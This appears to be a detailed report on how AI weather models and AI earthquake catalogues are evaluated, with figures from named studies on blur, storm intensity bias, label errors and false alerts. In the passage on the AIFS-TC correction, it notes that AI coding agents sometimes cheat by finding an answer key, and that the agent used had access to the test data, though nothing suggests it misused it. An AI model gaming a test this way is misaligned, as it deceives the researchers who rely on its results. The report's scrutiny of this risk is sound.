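When forecasts are scored by squared error, one that predicts a violent storm but puts it one cell away scores worse than one that predicts a dry day. Forecasting the average outcome also scores better than choosing the likelier location, even when the forecaster is fairly sure of it. Suppose a storm will drop 100 mm of rain on cell A with probability p and on cell B otherwise. A forecast of 100 mm in A has an expected squared error of 20,000(1 − p). A forecast of the average outcome, 100p mm in A and 100(1 − p) mm in B, has an expected squared error of 20,000p(1 − p), which is smaller whenever p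 is below 1. At 90% certainty, the average forecast has an expected error of 1,800, compared with 2,000 for the forecast of 100 mm in A. But neither cell will get the average amount. If p is 50%, the average forecast is 50 mm in each cell, so it will never lead a river agency that issues warnings at 80 mm to issue one.

Averaging works well for hurricane tracks because the average of two predicted positions is a single position, where the forecaster can still place a full-strength hurricane. Averaging two wind maps that show the hurricane in different places produces a map with two weak storms.

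WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) notes that some scores used in training produce forecasts that are too smooth, while others produce too much rain. Bröcker and colleagues ask whether it is circular to train a model on one score and then judge it by the same one. At the least, such a test gives no information about anything the score leaves out.

In the WMO comparison, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues examined ten-day forecasts of winds high in the atmosphere and measured how much energy they carried in weather features of different sizes. All six AI models had too little energy in features smaller than about 2,000 km. The China Meteorological Administration's model was the most extreme, with a shortage that began at about 8,000 km. Beyond day seven, it also had the lowest errors for temperature in the middle of the atmosphere, so it would rank first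 by that error alone. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute these low errors to the model suppressing features it could not predict.

In hybrid models, an AI forecast steers the large-scale flow of a physics-based model, which fills in the detail. The hybrids' temperature errors were 0.1–0.2°C larger than those of the AI forecasts that steered them, apparently because the hybrids had more small-scale variation. A forecaster looking for a line of storms might well still prefer the hybrid for that detail.

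Measuring a forecast's energy can reveal blur, but it can't determine how much blur to accept. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) say that more aggressive training could have improved the model's main scores but would have increased blur, so ECMWF settled on a "subjective compromise". The compromise still visibly affects the forecasts. Observed skies are most often either clear or overcast, but the AIFS predicted too many partly cloudy skies, and too few days with more than 10 mm of rain. Whether these errors matter depends on the user, so someone who knows how people use the forecast needs to decide how much blur is acceptable.

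### A good average with a failure inside it

The AIFS also shows that a model can do very well overall and fail at one vital task. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), it predicted hurricane tracks in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025 with smaller errors than the NHC's official forecast. But it did no better than the simple statistical baseline at predicting the storms' strength.

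Such a failure would barely change a global score. Suppose a model's map of the world has 500,000 cells and the core of a hurricane covers 20 of them. If the forecast wind is 50 knots too weak in all 20, the average error over the whole map rises by 20 × 50 / 500,000, or 0.002 knots. A buyer who compared only global scores would have missed the weakness, although specialists at ECMWF knew about it.

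In August 2026, ECMWF and the University of Cambridge published a method for correcting the AIFS's storm forecasts. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) trained a second program to predict the AIFS's errors from its forecast of the storm and its surroundings. They trained it on storms from 2016–2024 and tested it on storms from 2025. The table gives average errors in maximum wind speed, in knots, for forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead.

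| Storms in 2025 | AIFS | AIFS, corrected | Google's model | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | none |
| Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapid intensification, same two basins | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

The uncorrected model's forecasts were on average 28.8 knots too weak worldwide, almost exactly the average size of its errors. Nearly all the errors must therefore have been in the same direction, which is why a fairly simple correction could remove so much of the error.

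The last three columns differ too little to rank. For rapid intensification, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected model runs from 14.8 to 29.3 knots, and its forecasts in these cases were still 19.5 knots too weak on average. The test was also slightly unfair to the NHC, because the two AI forecasts arrive too late for the official forecast they are compared with. A retrained version that allowed for a 12-hour delay gave similar results.

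The failure came partly from training on squared error, which rewards blurred forecasts. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, attribute it to both the training method and a grid too coarse for a hurricane's core. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares models trained in different ways to separate some of the causes. When ECMWF trained a model on long chains of the model's own forecasts, as it does for the operational AIFS, the predicted tracks improved but the predicted storms were far too weak. A model fine-tuned without those chains kept most of the gain in track accuracy and predicted intensity about as well as the physics-based model.

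Leaving out the chains doesn't fully solve the problem. Germany's weather service trained AICON without them, but Göcke and colleagues found that it still underestimated the strength of Typhoon Sinlaku, a Category 5 storm in April 2026, even more than their physics-based model did. Google instead included the recorded strength of past storms in its model's training data.

The problem also occurs outside the tropics. In *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) followed more than 1,000 storms over one winter in seven AI models. The models predicted the storms' tracks about as accurately as ECMWF's physics-based model, but their intensity predictions were persistently biased.

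An average over places can be just as misleading. In the African rainfall test, the AI models were typically about 5% better than the physics-based model. But they did better in wet regions, while the physics-based model did better in dry, high areas, where its finer grid captures the effect of mountains on rain. A weather service in dry highlands would therefore pick the wrong model if it relied on the continental average. Nath and colleagues found this difference because they knew to separate regions by rainfall and elevation before they calculated anything.

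### Testing on dangerous weather

Average scores can hide failures in dangerous weather, so testers can score that weather separately. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides a public set of test cases from 2020–2024 for this purpose. It covers heat waves, major freezes, outbreaks of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that can bring floods. Where possible, testers compare forecasts with thermometer readings, storm reports and recorded cyclone tracks instead of a reanalysis, which has its own biases.

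Testers choose what to measure based on what harms people. In a heat wave, the overnight low matters as well as the afternoon high, since people who can't cool down at night are more likely to die. For the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, the AIFS predicted the high better than ECMWF's physics-based model at every lead time, but none of the AI models tested predicted the low better than the physics-based model. A single score for day and night temperatures would have obscured that difference.

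Testing a tool only on disasters that happened leaves out false alarms, as the NHC's detection scores for rapid intensification did. Aitken and colleagues imagine a group that boasts of having predicted the last three great floods, when its model had predicted ten and seven of them never happened.

McGovern and colleagues guard against this by adding "marginal" days, when the weather was less severe, for heat, freezes and thunderstorms. On outbreak days the AI models outlined the area at risk from severe thunderstorms better than the physics-based model did, but on marginal days they generally predicted too much risk, which testing on outbreak days alone would not have shown. The benchmark has no marginal days for tropical cyclones, and all 98 cyclones in it made landfall, so a model that sent too many storms ashore would not score worse for it.

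Training and test data can overlap here too. ECMWF trained the version of the AIFS that became operational in 2025 on data up to 2022, so testing that version on the 2021 heat wave would reuse weather from its training data. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that some recent models are trained on the whole period, and argue that developers should leave those five years out of training so that everyone can use the same test. Developers have a reason to refuse because training on recent data improves their models.

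### Forecasts recorded in advance

In prospective verification, the tester stores each forecast when the tool produces it and scores it once the outcome is known. The developer cannot have trained the tool on that outcome, because it had not happened yet. Much of the evidence on Google's hurricane model is convincing because the National Hurricane Center scored forecasts its staff had received in real time.

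Aitken and colleagues recommend that forecast suppliers deposit their forecasts in a public archive on the day they issue them. A company that does not want to give its forecasts away can instead leave them with a trusted third party or publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code, which will not match if the company has changed even one number. The supplier should also issue forecasts on a fixed schedule, so that testers can count its false alarms. If farmers receive only a yes-or-no warning, testers should score the warning as well as the probabilities behind it.

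Live forecasts also reveal problems with inputs. The river tool may have trained on gauge readings that hydrologists had cleaned up, but in live use it gets raw readings. Allen and colleagues tested how much this kind of difference affected the hurricane correction. When they replaced the revised record of each storm's starting position and strength with the estimates available at the time, the average error rose by no more than 0.3 knots.

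Live results for that correction would also help rule out misuse of the test data. An AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, designed, trained and evaluated the correction in a few hours. Allen set the goal, the permitted data and the test, and the team checked the results. Aitken and colleagues warn that AI agents sometimes cheat on a task, for example by finding the answer key, and that a researcher must be able to confirm that an agent did not use the test data improperly. This agent had access to the answers because it downloaded the storm records and ran the 2025 evaluation itself. Nothing suggests that it misused them, and others can check the published code. A simpler check would be to test the correction on storms that formed after the code was published.

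ECMWF treats the correction as a prototype. Maier-Gerber and colleagues say the next steps are to run it in real time, stress-test it and evaluate it with specialist forecasters in ECMWF's member countries. In September 2026, Local 10 cautioned that the correction was still based on the single-run version of the AIFS, while hurricane forecasters rely more on the ensembles. The ensemble forecasts are therefore still likely to show hurricanes as too weak.

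Prospective verification is slow. Suppose the river town has two floods in one winter. A tool that detects 75% of floods has a 56% chance of catching both, and a much worse tool that detects 50% has a 25% chance, so the agency can't reliably tell them apart after one winter. It could pool results from many towns, but a single storm often floods several at once, so ten floods may provide only two or three independent tests.

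A practical approach is to test a tool on both rerun and live forecasts. Germany's weather service evaluated AICON over a full year, using forecasts it had rerun for March to September 2025 and live forecasts from then until February 2026. Reruns produce results quickly, and live forecasts show whether the tool performs as well in real use.

### What forecasters notice in daily use

Every test described so far requires someone to decide in advance what to measure. Forecasters who use a tool every day can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. Bröcker and colleagues give the example of forecast rain over a desert, and say skilled people typically find such errors by looking at maps. They doubt that anyone can easily turn that ability into a general set of scores.

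During AICON's trial, the German weather service's forecasters compared it with other models almost daily. They judged it about as good as the physics-based model and useful in their work. They found that it predicted frontal rain better than showers, sometimes exaggerated the effect of hills on rain, and tended to underestimate strong winds. The service's measurements of small-scale energy independently support their impression that its maps were smoother.

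Göcke and colleagues report no numbers from this exercise because the forecasters did not use quantitative measures. It is therefore unknown how often the forecast winds were too weak, or whether the forecasters remembered the bad days better than the good ones. They thought AICON's rain forecasts were equal to the physics-based model's, but rain gauges around the world showed that AICON was better at predicting daily totals for the first two days. The forecasters may have missed a real improvement, or there may have been none in central Europe, where they mostly looked.

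Forecasters who test a tool in daily use can also miss a glaring error if it lies outside their usual work. AICON forecasts absurdly heavy rain at isolated points along coasts, always in the same places. This fault appears only after about 72 hours and then gets worse, but the forecasters mainly examined the first three days, over Germany and its neighbours. The fault is clear when a map of week-ahead forecasts for the Mediterranean is compared with satellite estimates of rain.

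Forecasters elsewhere want a similar trial period. Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026), in *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, held workshops with 50 forecasters in 2024 and 2025. Those asked about AI models wanted them to match or beat existing models in standard tests, including in extreme weather. They also wanted to run the AI models beside existing ones for at least 6–12 months, long enough to cover many kinds of weather.

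The workshops also give some idea of how reliable such judgements are. The forecasters wrote down how well the existing physics-based models handled different kinds of weather, and were confident in 81% of their comments. Several of their opinions matched weaknesses that Remes and colleagues knew from formal tests, and they also commented on fog and low cloud, which weather stations capture poorly. But they formed these opinions mainly from their own shifts and from talking to colleagues. Fifty people may therefore believe that a model is bad at fog because one forecaster saw it fail on a few mornings and persuaded the others.

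An agency can test what forecasters notice about a model while still benefiting from their observations. When a forecaster suspects that a model underestimates strong winds, verification staff can write the suspicion down, choose a wind speed and count the errors in the following months' forecasts. They should use new forecasts because the old ones prompted the suspicion. Under the plan for the WMO comparison, operational meteorologists will rate rain forecasts without knowing which model produced them, which should stop their opinions of AI from influencing the ratings.

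A trial's results also apply only to the version tested. ECMWF ran a trial version of the AIFS four times a day from October 2023. The version it made operational in February 2025 was a retrained model with new variables, and six months later ECMWF had to replace it to correct a fault in its rain forecasts. Moldovan and colleagues nevertheless recommend regular retraining to keep up with changes in the model's inputs. An agency that retrained once a year and gave every version the trial that the Norwegian forecasters want would be testing for at least half of each year. It would probably have to reserve long trials for major changes and test other versions on a fixed set of past storms.

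## Finding errors in AI earthquake catalogues and their training data

Most earthquakes are too small for anyone to feel, so recordings are the only evidence of them. When an AI tool and an analyst read a recording differently, someone has to look at it again. When there are millions of recordings, an error audit depends largely on choosing which ones to check.

### From recordings to a catalogue

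Before AI, most seismic networks found earthquake waves with a simple program that compares the average energy of the last moment of shaking with the average over a longer period. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the program marks a possible arrival for the associator to group with marks from other stations.

An earthquake's calculated location depends on the arrival times marked for its P and S waves. P waves travel through the Earth's crust at about 6 km per second and S waves at about 3.5 km per second, so the gap between their arrivals grows by 1/3.5 − 1/6, or 0.119 seconds, with every kilometre. A gap of ten seconds puts the earthquake about 84 km from the station. Distances from several stations narrow the location down to a point. If someone marks the S wave two seconds late at one station, the earthquake appears about 17 km too far from that station.

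Analysts then review the result, as Ruppert, Barcheck and Abers describe in *Enhanced Regional Earthquake Catalog With Alaska Amphibious Community Seismic Experiment Data* for earthquakes off southern Alaska in 2018–19. The software proposed an event whenever marks from at least four stations were consistent with a single earthquake. Student analysts reviewed every event, moved badly placed marks, added missing ones and recalculated the location. They deleted earthquakes from outside the region and "bogus events" that the software had assembled from glitches and bursts of noise. A supervising seismologist checked their work and calculated the magnitudes of the new events. The finished catalogue had 7,242 earthquakes, of which 2,279 were new.

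Large earthquakes need review too. After an October 2025 earthquake on Alaska's Kenai Peninsula, analysts lowered the automatic magnitude from 5.6 to 5.4, according to Nadin's *A Complete Overhaul*.

AI phase pickers use patterns learned from analysts' marks instead of the simple energy test, so they can find much weaker waves. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards End-to-End Earthquake Monitoring Using a Multitask Deep Learning Model* that catalogues made with more sensitive methods are often five to ten times larger. For a year of earthquakes in central Italy in 2016–17, the routine catalogue lists 82,356 events and the one made with the AI picker PhaseNet lists 900,050.

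Some of that increase came from extra stations, so *Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog* (2026) compared the two catalogues using the same stations. It estimated the magnitude of completeness, the smallest magnitude that the network reliably detects, at every point on a map of the region. For P waves, the median was 1.6 with the routine method and 0.5 with the AI picker, and the AI picker's value was lower everywhere on the map. Since earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit decrease in magnitude, a fall of 1.1 should multiply the number in the catalogue by about 12. But the AI picker's sensitivity varied more from station to station than the routine method's, so network operators can't assume that a picker that works well at one station will work well at another.

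Analysts can't review catalogues of this size. Nadin (2026) reports in *2025 Seismicity Year in Review* that Alaska's analysts already process 35,000 to 55,000 events in a typical year. A catalogue five times larger would give them at least 175,000 events a year.

### An audit of eight training datasets

The analysts' marks from which pickers learn contain mistakes. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza (2025), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets*, checked 8.6 million recordings in eight datasets that developers use to train and test pickers. They found four types of error:

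- A recording contains an earthquake that nobody labelled, in addition to the one somebody did.
- A recording labelled as noise contains an earthquake.
- A label marks an arrival where the recording shows no earthquake, for example because the instrument had stopped working.
- A label marks a real arrival at the wrong time, sometimes by several seconds.

The counts cover only the first two types of error, because the automatic checks for the others did not work consistently across datasets. The table gives the share of recordings with each.

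| Dataset | Region | Earthquake recordings | With an unlabelled earthquake | Noise recordings | With an earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iquique | Chile | 13,400 | 3.84% | none | – |
| ETHZ | Switzerland | 36,743 | 2.58% | none | – |
| PNW | US Pacific Northwest | 183,909 | 2.15% | 51,462 | 0.87% |
| TXED | Texas | 312,231 | 1.49% | 207,458 | 0.008% |
| STEAD | Worldwide | 1,030,231 | 0.01% | 235,426 | 0.08% |
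| INSTANCE | Italy | 1,159,249 | 7.98% | 132,288 | 1.93% |
| AQ2009 | L'Aquila, Italy | 1,258,006 | 6.92% | none | – |
| CEED | California | 4,140,530 | 6.12% | none | – |

Aguilar Suarez and Beroza report an average error rate of 3.9%. This is the unweighted average of the eight rates for unlabelled earthquakes, so the small Chilean dataset counts as much as the Californian one, which is 300 times larger. Across all the earthquake recordings combined, the rate is about 5.5%. A developer who trains on the largest datasets will therefore encounter a higher error rate than 3.9%.

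Part of the variation comes from the length of the recordings. Those in STEAD and the Texas dataset last 60 seconds, while the others last 120 or 150 seconds, which leaves more time for a second earthquake. But even per minute of recording, INSTANCE has more than twice the Texas rate. Many of its recordings come from intense earthquake sequences, in which up to ten earthquakes can occur within two minutes, and analysts working through these sequences do not mark every wave they can see.

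Missing labels can harm a picker because training penalises it for finding earthquakes that the analyst left out. They also distort its test score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 recordings with one labelled earthquake each, and 80 of them also contain an unlabelled one. A perfect picker would find all 1,080 earthquakes, but the test would count 80 of them as false alarms and give it a precision of 93%. A worse picker that missed the unlabelled earthquakes would score higher. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza did not retrain a picker on corrected labels, so it is still unclear how much the errors matter in practice.

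### Using pickers to check the labels pickers learned from

Because 8.6 million recordings were too many to check by hand, Aguilar Suarez and Beroza ran two AI pickers on them: PhaseNet, which Beroza helped to develop, and EQTransformer. To find unlabelled earthquakes, they flagged recordings in which both pickers detected an arrival that was missing from the labels. For noise recordings, a single arrival detected by both was enough.

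The method is partly circular because both pickers learned from labels with the same kinds of error. If analysts routinely skip faint earthquakes that come just after strong ones, a picker trained on their marks may learn to skip them too, and the audit will count those recordings as correct. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza acknowledge this and suspect they missed such cases.

The very low error rate for STEAD is the hardest to interpret. EQTransformer's developers trained it on STEAD, so it may have learned to reproduce that dataset's labelling mistakes. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza credit careful quality control by the people who built the dataset, and they may well be right. PhaseNet learned from Northern California recordings, and the Californian dataset draws partly on the Northern California archive (*California Earthquake Dataset for Machine Learning and Cloud Computing*, 2025). That dataset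 still had one of the highest error rates, so a picker can evidently find errors in data similar to its training data. An analyst could settle whether STEAD's labels are that accurate by labelling a few hundred random recordings from it without seeing the existing labels or the pickers' output.

Aguilar Suarez and Beroza call their 3.9% a lower bound because they required two pickers to agree and left out two types of error. It would be one if nearly all the flags were correct, but most of those in the Texas noise recordings were wrong. The pickers flagged 458 of these recordings, and Aguilar Suarez and Beroza looked at every one and found a clear earthquake in only 16 (3%). In STEAD, they kept the flags on 194 of 208 noise recordings (93%) and rejected the other 14 as instrument glitches. Only a person looking at the recordings could discover that the same procedure was so much less accurate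 in one dataset than in the other.

Without the manual check, the error rate for the Texas noise recordings would have been 0.22%, almost 30 times too high. A developer who trusted the flags would also have discarded 442 recordings without a clear earthquake. Those recordings are a tiny part of the dataset, but a picker probably has most to learn from noise in which two pickers both wrongly detect an earthquake.

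The pickers produced 253,309 flags for the Californian earthquake recordings. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza inspected random samples of flagged recordings and adjusted their criteria to avoid flagging good ones, but they do not say what share of the final flags they confirmed. At ten seconds per flag, an analyst would need about 700 hours to check them all. Checking a random sample of a few hundred would take less than an hour and would show whether most of the flags are right, as in STEAD, or wrong, as in Texas.

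### How much a spot check can establish

The same sampling works for a finished catalogue. Suppose an analyst draws n events at random and finds that every one is a real earthquake. If a share p of the whole catalogue is false, the chance of drawing n real events in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

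(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. An analyst who finds no errors in 100 events can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the catalogue's events are false. A clean sample of 300 lowers the limit to 1%, and one of 3,000 lowers it to 0.1%. The size of the catalogue hardly matters, so a sample of 300 gives about the same limit for the 900,050 events in central Italy as for a list of 10,000.

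The rule holds only if the analyst recognises every false event. If she would notice only 80% of them, a clean sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.25%, not 1%. The sampled events must also come from the whole catalogue. A sample from one quiet week would give little information about the days after a large earthquake, when false events are most likely.

Spot checks of AI earthquake catalogues often find many errors. Caredda, Isken and colleagues (2025), in *Improving microearthquake detection in the Val d'Agri region (Southern Italy)*, used PhaseNet to search 33 months of recordings around Europe's largest onshore oil field. One of their two methods produced 21,617 events. They inspected 100 at random and confirmed 52 as real earthquakes with reliable locations. Some of the others were real but lay outside the study area, and some were too faint to judge. They then removed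 events with poor locations, drew another 100 and confirmed 88. With a sample of that size, the true share of the remaining events that could be confirmed could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%.

Random sampling is a poor way to find errors in the records of large earthquakes, because large earthquakes are rare. In a catalogue complete down to magnitude 0.5, only about one event in 1,000 is above magnitude 3.5, so a sample of 300 will usually contain none. Yet a false magnitude 4.8 event matters far more to a local hazard estimate than a false magnitude 0.6 event.

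Slides from a 2025 training workshop, AI4EPS's *Earthquake Catalog*, therefore also recommend a targeted search. They advise seismologists to "think like an analyst", which means sorting the events missing from the official catalogue by magnitude or depth and looking at the recordings of the most surprising ones. For example, in an AI catalogue of the January 2020 earthquakes in southwestern Puerto Rico, the largest event missing from the official catalogue, with a magnitude of 4.8 and a supposed depth of 28 km, was a false detection in the trailing vibrations of a larger earthquake. Another missing event, of magnitude 4.3 and 6 km deep, was real.

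Analysts can also recognise real signals that do not come from local earthquakes. Quarry blasts happen in working hours near a known quarry. Sound waves in the air cross a network much more slowly than seismic waves, while waves from a very deep, distant earthquake reach all its stations almost at once. After seeing enough false events like those in Puerto Rico, the seismologists turned what they had learned into an automatic rule, much as Australia's forecasters did with mountain winds. Their program deletes an event if it follows another within 45 seconds, is close to it in magnitude, and has few arrivals, at least five fewer than the earlier event.

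### Where false events come from

False events can come from the associator even if every pick marks a real wave. Liao and Lee (2026), in *QuakeConsensus*, measured this in Taiwan using tests with known answers. They put the picks of each of 28,129 known earthquakes in its own 20-minute window and added unrelated picks from the same day, shifted in time so that they no longer fitted together. A second test used 11,917 often overlapping aftershocks of the magnitude 7.4 Hualien earthquake of April 2024.

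In a comparison of five associators, an event counted as false if it combined unrelated picks, split one earthquake in two, merged two into one or put an earthquake in the wrong place. The share of false events ranged from 5.3% to 10.2% across the programs in the first test, and from 11.8% to 46.8% in the aftershock test. A network that had checked its associator only in quiet times could therefore greatly overestimate the program's reliability after a large earthquake.

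Liao and Lee then kept only the events that at least two of the five programs had found. This cut the share of false events to 4.2% in the first test and 11.5% in the second. The number of programs that found an event was also a good guide to whether it was real. In the first test, 27% of the events found by just two programs were false, compared with 1% of those found by all five. This count is a better basis for selective review than a single tool's stated confidence because it comes from comparing several tools. An analyst with time to check only a few hundred events should start with those that just two programs found.

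Agreement among programs can't remove an error they share. In the first test, most of the false events that remained after the vote were real earthquakes assigned to the wrong place, and the vote didn't separate aftershocks that several programs had merged. Southern California's planned AI catalogue may have a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues keep an arrival if one picker finds it repeatedly or several pickers find it. But they trained all four pickers on examples produced by the same rule-based program, so all four may well repeat that program's errors.

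### Earthquakes that the catalogue leaves out

Checking the events in a catalogue doesn't reveal the earthquakes it missed. Suppose a region has 1,000 earthquakes in a month, and a picker detects 900 of them with no false detections. An analyst could check all 900, confirm that every one is genuine, and still not know that 100 are missing. To measure misses, she has to start from a list of earthquakes found without the picker.

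Aguilar Suarez and Beroza compared AI results with the US Geological Survey's catalogue. They report that AI pickers miss about 10% of the arrivals in that catalogue, and that AI catalogues miss up to 10% of the earthquakes in routine catalogues. They give only these results and refer to a manuscript in preparation for the rest, so the estimates are provisional.

Independent errors would not explain the two figures. A picker that independently missed each arrival with a chance of 10% would lose only about one earthquake in 600, if each earthquake had ten arrivals and the associator needed six. Missing arrivals must therefore be concentrated in certain earthquakes, or the network must lose earthquakes at a later step. Either way, the missing tenth is unlikely to be a random sample of the earthquakes, and someone using the catalogue to study one fault could be missing much more than a tenth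 of the earthquakes there.

Results from Italy are broadly consistent with the estimate. Caredda and colleagues made two AI catalogues of earthquakes around the oil field, which recovered 93% and 77% of the 5,030 earthquakes that analysts had listed. Some of the losses came from the filters that removed false events, since a stricter filter also discards real earthquakes. Both AI catalogues still contained about twice as many events as the analysts' list.

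Ruppert and colleagues ran EQTransformer on recordings from Alaska and compared its picks with the analysts'. It found 59% of the P waves and 63% of the S waves, compared with 99% and 96% on its own test data. It found 79% of the P waves within 100 km of an earthquake, but only 29% beyond 250 km. The developers had trained it on land stations, while about half of the Alaska stations were on the seabed. This difference explains only part of the drop, because EQTransformer did about equally well on land and seabed stations except near the outer edge of the ocean trench.

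The picks it did make were accurate, with a median timing error of no more than 0.02 seconds. In Eos' *AI is changing our understanding of earthquakes* (2025), Mousavi, who led EQTransformer's development, says that AI picking is at least as accurate as human picking. That may be true for the timing of the waves a picker finds, but a picker with accurate timing can still miss waves that an analyst would find.

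Noel, West and Ruppert (2024), in *Machine Learning Earthquake Catalog Performance for Characteristic Alaska Settings*, took an AI picker trained on worldwide data and tested it in four parts of Alaska. An earlier stage of the work, which Noel and West (2023) describe in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Assisted Earthquake Phase Detection Performance*, deliberately included places with few stations and with signals from volcanoes and glaciers. In all four regions, the AI catalogue matched the analysts' catalogue better than the existing real-time system did. But depending on the region, it also mistook other signals for earthquakes or missed large earthquakes that people had felt. Noel and colleagues conclude that Alaska needs a picker trained on local data.

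A seismic network can guard against missing large earthquakes with little extra effort by running the older detector alongside the AI picker. The older detector uses a simple energy test, which is unlikely to miss a large earthquake nearby. An analyst would then check any sizeable event that only one of the two found.

Comparing an AI catalogue with an official one works only for periods that analysts have finished reviewing, and after a large earthquake that review can take years. Until it is complete, a low count of missed earthquakes may only mean that nobody has looked for them yet. According to the 2025 workshop slides, the review of aftershocks from the 2019 earthquakes at Ridgecrest, California, was 45% complete for 7 July and less than 10% complete for every later day that month. In Puerto Rico, the AI catalogue seemed to miss many earthquakes in the periods that analysts had fully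 reviewed.

Tests like Liao and Lee's avoid this problem by hiding known earthquakes among unrelated picks. Even their combined method recovered only 93% of the earthquakes in the first test and 84% of the aftershocks. Their tests start from picks, so they can't measure how many earthquakes the picker missed. The earthquakes in the first test were also larger and better recorded than usual.

The most direct check is for analysts to read random stretches of raw recording without seeing the picker's marks. If they find 300 earthquakes and the AI catalogue has them all, then by the 3/n rule it misses fewer than about 1% of the earthquakes an analyst can see. This is slow work, but a network needs to do it only occasionally and can deliberately include the days after a large earthquake.

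### What the tools do for analysts in Southern California

The Southern California Seismic Network has avoided much of the risk by using PhaseNet mainly to refine data on small earthquakes that its older system has already detected. If PhaseNet misses a wave, the earthquake is still in the system, and an analyst can add the wave's arrival time by hand. Tepp and colleagues found that PhaseNet's arrival times were slightly closer to the analysts' than the older method's, and that the resulting earthquake locations were more accurate.

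The network also uses AI on "triggers", groups of nearby picks that its real-time system could not assemble into an earthquake. Tepp, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Automatic Post-Processing at the Southern California Seismic Network* that there can be a few hundred triggers a week and that only about 10% contain an event. Analysts spent time reviewing them for little gain, and the network's staff hoped to stop reviewing them altogether. The staff did not yet know whether PhaseNet had reduced the analysts' overall workload.

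In 2025, Tepp and colleagues reported that both changes had helped to reduce it. The new program correctly detects events in 65–70% of the triggers that contain them, with a false event rate of around 5%. In a week with 300 triggers, about 30 would contain an event. The program would find about 20 of these, and if no analyst checked the remaining triggers, the catalogue would miss about ten small events.

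That may be worthwhile if the analysts use the time on larger earthquakes. But the ten lost events would probably not be a random sample. They might come mostly from one remote area with few stations, and a fault there would then look quiet to researchers. An analyst could check this by reviewing a random tenth of the roughly 280 triggers that the program rejects each week. She would find about one missed event a week, or 50 a year, enough to estimate how many the program misses and whether they cluster in one place.

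## When a warning cannot wait for a specialist

A warning loses value while somebody checks it, whereas analysts can return to an earthquake recording weeks later and correct the catalogue. Hurricane forecasters have three hours to prepare each official forecast, but people near an earthquake may have only a few seconds before strong shaking arrives. The rule for selective review described earlier accounts for the specialist's time but not for what other people lose while they wait for her review.

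### What a delay costs

Suppose a flash-flood detector makes 100 detections, of which 90 are real. If an immediate alert about a real flood does 1 unit of good and a false alarm does c units of harm, sending every alert immediately has a net benefit of 90 − 10c. A c of 2, for example, means that one false alarm does as much harm as two timely alerts do good.

If a hydrologist checks each detection first, she removes 8 of the 10 false alarms, but the delay destroys 30% of the benefit of the true alerts. That leaves 0.7 × 90, or 63, so the reviewed alerts are worth 63 − 2c. Review is the better choice when

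63 − 2c > 90 − 10c

This simplifies to 8c > 27, so review is worthwhile only if c exceeds about 3.4. If the delay destroys a share d of the benefit instead of 30%, the threshold becomes 11.25d. The agency can also send no alerts, which has a value of 0. The table shows which of the three choices is best.

| Benefit lost to the delay | Value of reviewed alerts | Alert immediately if c is | Review first if c is | Send no alerts if c is |
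|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88.2 − 2c | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 44 | above 44 |
| 10% | 81 − 2c | below 1.1 | 1.1 to 40.5 | above 40.5 |
| 30% | 63 − 2c | below 3.4 | 3.4 to 31.5 | above 31.5 |
| 60% | 36 − 2c | below 6.8 | 6.8 to 18 | above 18 |
| 90% | 9 − 2c | below 9 | never | above 9 |

Once the delay for review destroys more than 80% of a warning's benefit, review is never the best choice. False alarms would justify the delay only if they were so harmful that the agency would do better to send no warning at all.

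The same formula shows how long a reviewer can take. If c is 2, review is worthwhile as long as the delay destroys less than about 18% of the alert's benefit. The reviewer has almost 18 minutes if the alert loses 1% of its original benefit every minute, but less than two seconds if it loses 10% every second.

Review is worth more when the detector is less reliable. If only 50 of the 100 detections were real, the threshold at a 30% loss would fall from 3.4 to about 0.4. Mistakes by the reviewer reduce the value of review. If she wrongly dismissed 5% of the real floods, the threshold would rise to 3.8.

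The value of c also depends on who receives the alert. A false alarm that sends out one fire engine wastes a crew's afternoon, while one that evacuates a town disrupts thousands of lives and may lead people to ignore the next warning. An agency can therefore send a detection straight to its crews but wait to alert the public until somebody has checked it.

### The false earthquake alert of December 2025

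The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, which warns people in California, Oregon and Washington of earthquakes that have already begun. Its software estimates an earthquake's location and size using data from the first stations to record it, then sends alerts before the strongest waves arrive. ShakeAlert is automated, but the USGS does not describe it as AI in its accounts of the false alert. The AI Incident Database lists the alert as *Incident 1303* but also calls the system only "automated". An AI tool doing the same job would have equally little time to send a warning.

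At 8:07 a.m. Pacific time on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Alerts sent through the government's wireless emergency system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems reached people as far away as San Francisco, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025). A scientist who works on the system told Graff that this was its first mistaken warning in six years of public alerts.

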